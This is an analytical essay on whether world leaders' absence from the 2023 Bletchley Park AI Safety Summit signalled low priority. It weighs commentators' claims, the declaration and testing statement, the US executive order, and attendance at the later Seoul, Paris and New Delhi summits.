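A signal is an act from which other people infer someone's priorities or intentions, and a costly act is stronger evidence than a cheap one. A leader's time is costly, so commentators had some reason to look for meaning in who came to Bletchley. In steps, the critics' argument is:

1. Leaders have little time, so the meetings they attend show what they give priority to.
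2. Most of the G7 leaders whom Sunak invited did not travel to Bletchley.
3. They stayed away because they gave the summit low priority.
4. The summit therefore lacked authority.

Few critics spelled out every step of their reasoning, and they differed on what the leaders had undervalued, which could have been Britain as a host, the subject Britain had chosen, or the risks of AI.

### What the leaders had supposedly undervalued

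Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, was concerned with Britain's ability to bring the people it wants to a meeting. He told Bloomberg News in October that the summit was about Sunak "appearing as a world leader", and "so it does matter who turns up". He expected global approaches to AI to come out of meetings with the United States and the EU, because Britain was too small a market to decide them alone. Menon explained why absences would hurt Sunak but did not explain why the leaders were staying away.

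Others connected the summit to Brexit. Chris Smyth of The Times, quoted in The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*, thought Sunak wanted to "prove that Britain has recovered from its post-Brexit meltdown". After the summit, Australia's Lowy Institute argued in *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* that Britain could not shape EU rules and that Washington did not see it as a relevant partner. In the state-run Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance*, a Chinese commentator also doubted that the United States would accept British leadership.

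Many people criticised the summit's focus on frontier AI, but seldom to explain why leaders stayed away. According to PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*, the advisory firm Global Counsel found political, business and academic figures highly critical of the government for putting existential risk above bias and misinformation. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the agenda was largely about "models that don't exist yet". The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, came closest to linking the focus to the absences when, a week before the summit, it mentioned criticism of the "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks" and, in the next sentence, the difficulty of winning leaders over.

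Politico, also quoted in The Week, attributed the absence of "star names" to a view among American and EU officials that the summit was an "irritating distraction" from their own work on AI governance. Before the summit, an EU official similarly told reporters that with the G7 process "we were well covered", but ended with "why not?" (PoliticsHome).

This complaint about duplication is hard to reconcile with the complaint about focus. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that British officials had chosen a narrow subject partly because the G7, the OECD and others already covered the rest. A broader agenda would have overlapped more with their work.

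Few people, if any, seem to have claimed that the leaders missing from Bletchley were indifferent to AI risk. The nearest example concerns the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Fast Company Middle East reported that Canada and the Netherlands would send no representatives, and that experts took this as a sign that the movement towards a global agreement on AI was faltering. Trudeau did, however, join the leaders' session by video.

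### Whether staying away meant low priority

Attendance reveals something about a leader's priorities, but a leader can have several reasons to travel. Meloni, for example, had talks with Sunak that morning and a G7 presidency to promote. Absence reveals less, because leaders miss nearly every meeting they could attend. Keir Starmer, who became Britain's prime minister in 2024, missed a later AI summit. *Keir Starmer's Absence from the AI Summit*, an article in the student newspaper The Courier, warned that investors might question his government's commitment to AI. But his government was running the safety institute that Sunak had founded, so his absence was a poor guide to its interest in AI.

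Most G7 leaders did not travel to the summit. The weakest step in the argument is inferring from this that they considered it a low priority. Macron, Biden and Trudeau had other engagements. Leaders do choose their engagements, but those choices show only that Bletchley ranked below an official visit or a summit at home in one particular week. A leader could make that choice and still care about the summit, especially if his government would be represented anyway.

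The format also gave leaders little reason to come. Ministers had the whole first day, and officials had negotiated the declaration beforehand. In the week before 21 October, Bloomberg News saw a draft that already described AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and officials hoped to settle the final wording by 25 October. The declaration was public before Sunak's session began, so a visiting leader could not have changed it.

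Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and called Bletchley "more a conference than a summit". In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he suggested "summit" may have been the wrong word, because Europeans associate it with exhausted leaders arguing over a text until four in the morning.

Scholz's absence fits the critics' argument best, because he had no known engagement on 2 November. PoliticsHome reported, without giving a source, that he was displeased that Sunak had not visited Germany as prime minister. If that was why he stayed away, his absence was a snub to Sunak and had little to do with AI. But Germany still sent its vice-chancellor, which would be odd if Scholz meant to snub Sunak.

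### What the absent leaders' governments agreed to

The United States, France, Germany and Canada backed the summit's declaration although their leaders were absent, and a day later they joined the UK government's statement on safety testing. This suggests that the absences did not deprive the summit of authority. The other parties to the statement were Australia, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the EU, along with ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

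In the statement, governments recognised their "increasing role" in making sure, under their own laws, that external evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries. The tests should take place before and after release and look for capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. Governments planned to invest in public testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances". They also planned to share results, when they could do so safely, with other countries where the model would be in use, and to work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

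None of this was binding. The governments said they "plan" to act but set no budget, penalty or deadline, apart from Britain's aim to have its own institute ready for the next generation of models. UKTN (2023) also described the companies' side of the deal as non-binding.

Sunak announced that the companies had agreed to give governments early access to their models, but the published statement contains no explicit promise of this. The companies recognised that developers are responsible for designing and running safety tests. TIME pointed out that Sunak had already announced "early or priority access" for Britain from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June, and that he did not explain what was new. He also did not say whether governments would receive a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or could only send it queries.

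Some accounts overstated how many governments joined the agreement. Cuéllar (2023) attended the closed final session as president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, he credited 28 governments, including China, Brazil and India, with a joint commitment to testing before release. The statement covers only ten countries and the EU, and does not include China, Brazil or India.

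Some of the governments later built testing capacity. Japan set up an AI safety institute in February 2024, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*. Canada put 50 million Canadian dollars into one in its 2024 budget, as the Canadian prime minister's office announced that May. Neither Kishida nor Trudeau had travelled to Bletchley, but their governments were clearly not neglecting the subject, though they might have founded the institutes without the summit.

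France went further and offered to host the next in-person summit. In the UK government's announcement of the declaration, a spokesperson for Macron's office said France was ready to join a "long-term collective effort" on the risks of frontier models. Hosting a summit is a much bigger commitment than sending a president for a day, so by the critics' reasoning the offer should outweigh Macron's absence. Hosting also gave France control of the next agenda, which may be partly why it offered.

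### Washington's claim to lead

Better evidence supports the view that Washington did not want to follow Britain's lead. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. According to TIME, the order required companies to notify the federal government when they trained potentially dangerous models and to share safety test results before releasing the models.

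On 1 November Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced at Bletchley that the United States would set up an AI safety institute, six days after Sunak had promised the "world's first". The institute would write guidelines for evaluating risks and help regulators with issues such as algorithmic discrimination and the watermarking of AI-generated material. Harris also announced it in her speech in London that day. In *AI regulation*, Shea, a former NATO official, quoted her claim in the speech that "America is the global leader" in AI and concluded that the United States seemed determined to organise the Western camp.

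Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Menon thought the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing of their announcements "insensitive". Raimondo told the summit that countries had to cooperate on global problems but that "we will compete as nations". A British official replied that Washington had told London about its AI safety institute months earlier and had planned the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official also described close cooperation, and Harris's team was pleased with the attention her speech received.

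Both accounts can be right, because the Americans could have cleared their plans with London and still wanted the credit. The United States also had the stronger industry. Bloomberg, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of what American companies attracted.

Martin, by contrast, argued that people in a more optimistic country would have seen a smaller power's initiative pushing a superpower to act. Cuéllar also counted Biden's executive order among the actions the summit had spurred. The timing fits this reading as well as it fits Menon's, but neither Martin nor Cuéllar showed that Biden would have acted later or asked less of companies without Bletchley.

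On either reading, the executive order counts against the idea that Biden did not care about AI risk, since imposing requirements on American companies was a bigger step than spending a day at Bletchley. It supports the idea that his administration would not cede leadership to Britain. But it does not explain his absence, because if he had wanted to upstage Sunak, he could have done so more thoroughly by coming.

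### Verdicts on the summit, and the Chinese answer

A week after the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government judged it a success in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023). He listed the testing agreement, the British institute, an international advisory panel, a scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the promise of more summits. He thought this would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes" two weeks earlier. But he also thought that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of leadership, and that British influence on AI might already have peaked.

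The Lowy Institute was much harsher about the declaration, calling it "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". It thought the declaration did not improve on the AI ethics recommendation that all 193 UNESCO member states had adopted in 2021, but that the testing agreement could have more substance if the companies cooperated. In ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expected the declaration to have no real effect on regulation. She saw more substance in the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and the G7 code of conduct.

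The missing leaders matter little to either verdict. Gill gave Sunak credit for attracting Harris and von der Leyen, and the Lowy Institute accepted that many important players attended but objected to what they had agreed. If the declaration was a collection of platitudes, Biden's signature would not have changed that. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also judged the summit by its results. In *On the UK Summit*, he regretted that the declaration neglected existential risk but called the event a success because governments had promised two more.

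Some defenders of the summit answered complaints about the guest list by pointing to China. In *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety*, Chace answered "cynics" who cited the small number of heads of state by arguing that China was one of only two countries that really mattered in the AI industry. Martin thought no global set of principles would be "worthy of the name" without Beijing's signature. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology, made a similar point in Henshall's (2023) *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later credited Britain with using its convening power to bring Washington and Beijing together, and observed growing concern about catastrophic risks among Chinese AI experts.

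Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that anyone who saw the United States and China coming together would "miss the forest for the trees", because the United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China only two weeks earlier. He suggested that joining safety talks might buy China time to develop its own AI. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

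China's part in the summit was limited, since it joined the declaration but not the testing statement and sent only a vice-minister. Chace and Martin rightly did not mark it down for its envoy's rank, because the Chinese government still took part and agreed to a text, which is what mattered. The same standard has to apply to the G7, so the United States should count as taking part even though it sent its vice-president rather than its president.

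### Attendance and agreement at later summits

The summits so far that drew more leaders have not consistently agreed on more, which suggests that leaders' attendance is not a good measure of support for AI safety.

| Summit | How leaders took part | What happened on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | One visiting head of government in person, three by video | 28 countries and the EU agreed a declaration on frontier AI; ten countries and the EU joined the testing statement |
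| Seoul, May 2024 | Online session | The same ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and a statement on cooperation in safety science |
| Paris, February 2025 | In person, at a summit with delegates from more than 100 countries | 58 countries signed a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; Britain and the United States refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 20 heads of state or government in person, with delegations from over 100 countries | "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven working-group themes |

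No leader had to travel for the Seoul session, which Yoon and Sunak co-chaired and which lasted less than two hours. Kishida sent a video message, and Australia joined only the final document, according to Japan's foreign ministry. Yet the governments moved from a general interest in testing towards cooperation on the science behind it.

The Paris summit drew many more leaders than Bletchley but dealt less with catastrophic risk. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts how France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to cover innovation and economic opportunity. Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. China sent a vice-premier, much more senior than its representative at Bletchley, and signed the summit's statement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

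Britain and the United States had almost opposite explanations for not signing the Paris statement. Britain said it did not go far enough on global governance or adequately address national security. JD Vance, the US vice-president, used his speech to warn against "excessive regulation". A missing signature is therefore also hard to interpret, and Britain's refusal may even have reflected a stronger interest in security risks than the statement did.

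Attendance at the New Delhi summit was high, but American support for a shared account of the risks had weakened. Narendra Modi, Macron and Guterres all spoke, and Modi opened an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors. The Indian organisers included safety alongside themes such as economic growth, skills and access to computing. Shortly before the summit, the United States withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report, part of the series that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

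The four summits show that a long list of leaders does not guarantee agreement on safety, but they are too few to show that leaders hinder it. The hosts also wanted different things. Britain invited a few countries to discuss a narrow subject, while France and India invited far more and also offered them investment and trade. The counts of leaders are only roughly comparable, because organisers and reporters use "heads of state" loosely.

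American politics also changed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI executive order on his first day. That change probably explains more of the shift in Washington's position than summit attendance does. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the following one in 2028. Either summit would help separate the effect of attendance from that of the agenda only if it drew many leaders and had a subject as narrow as Bletchley's.
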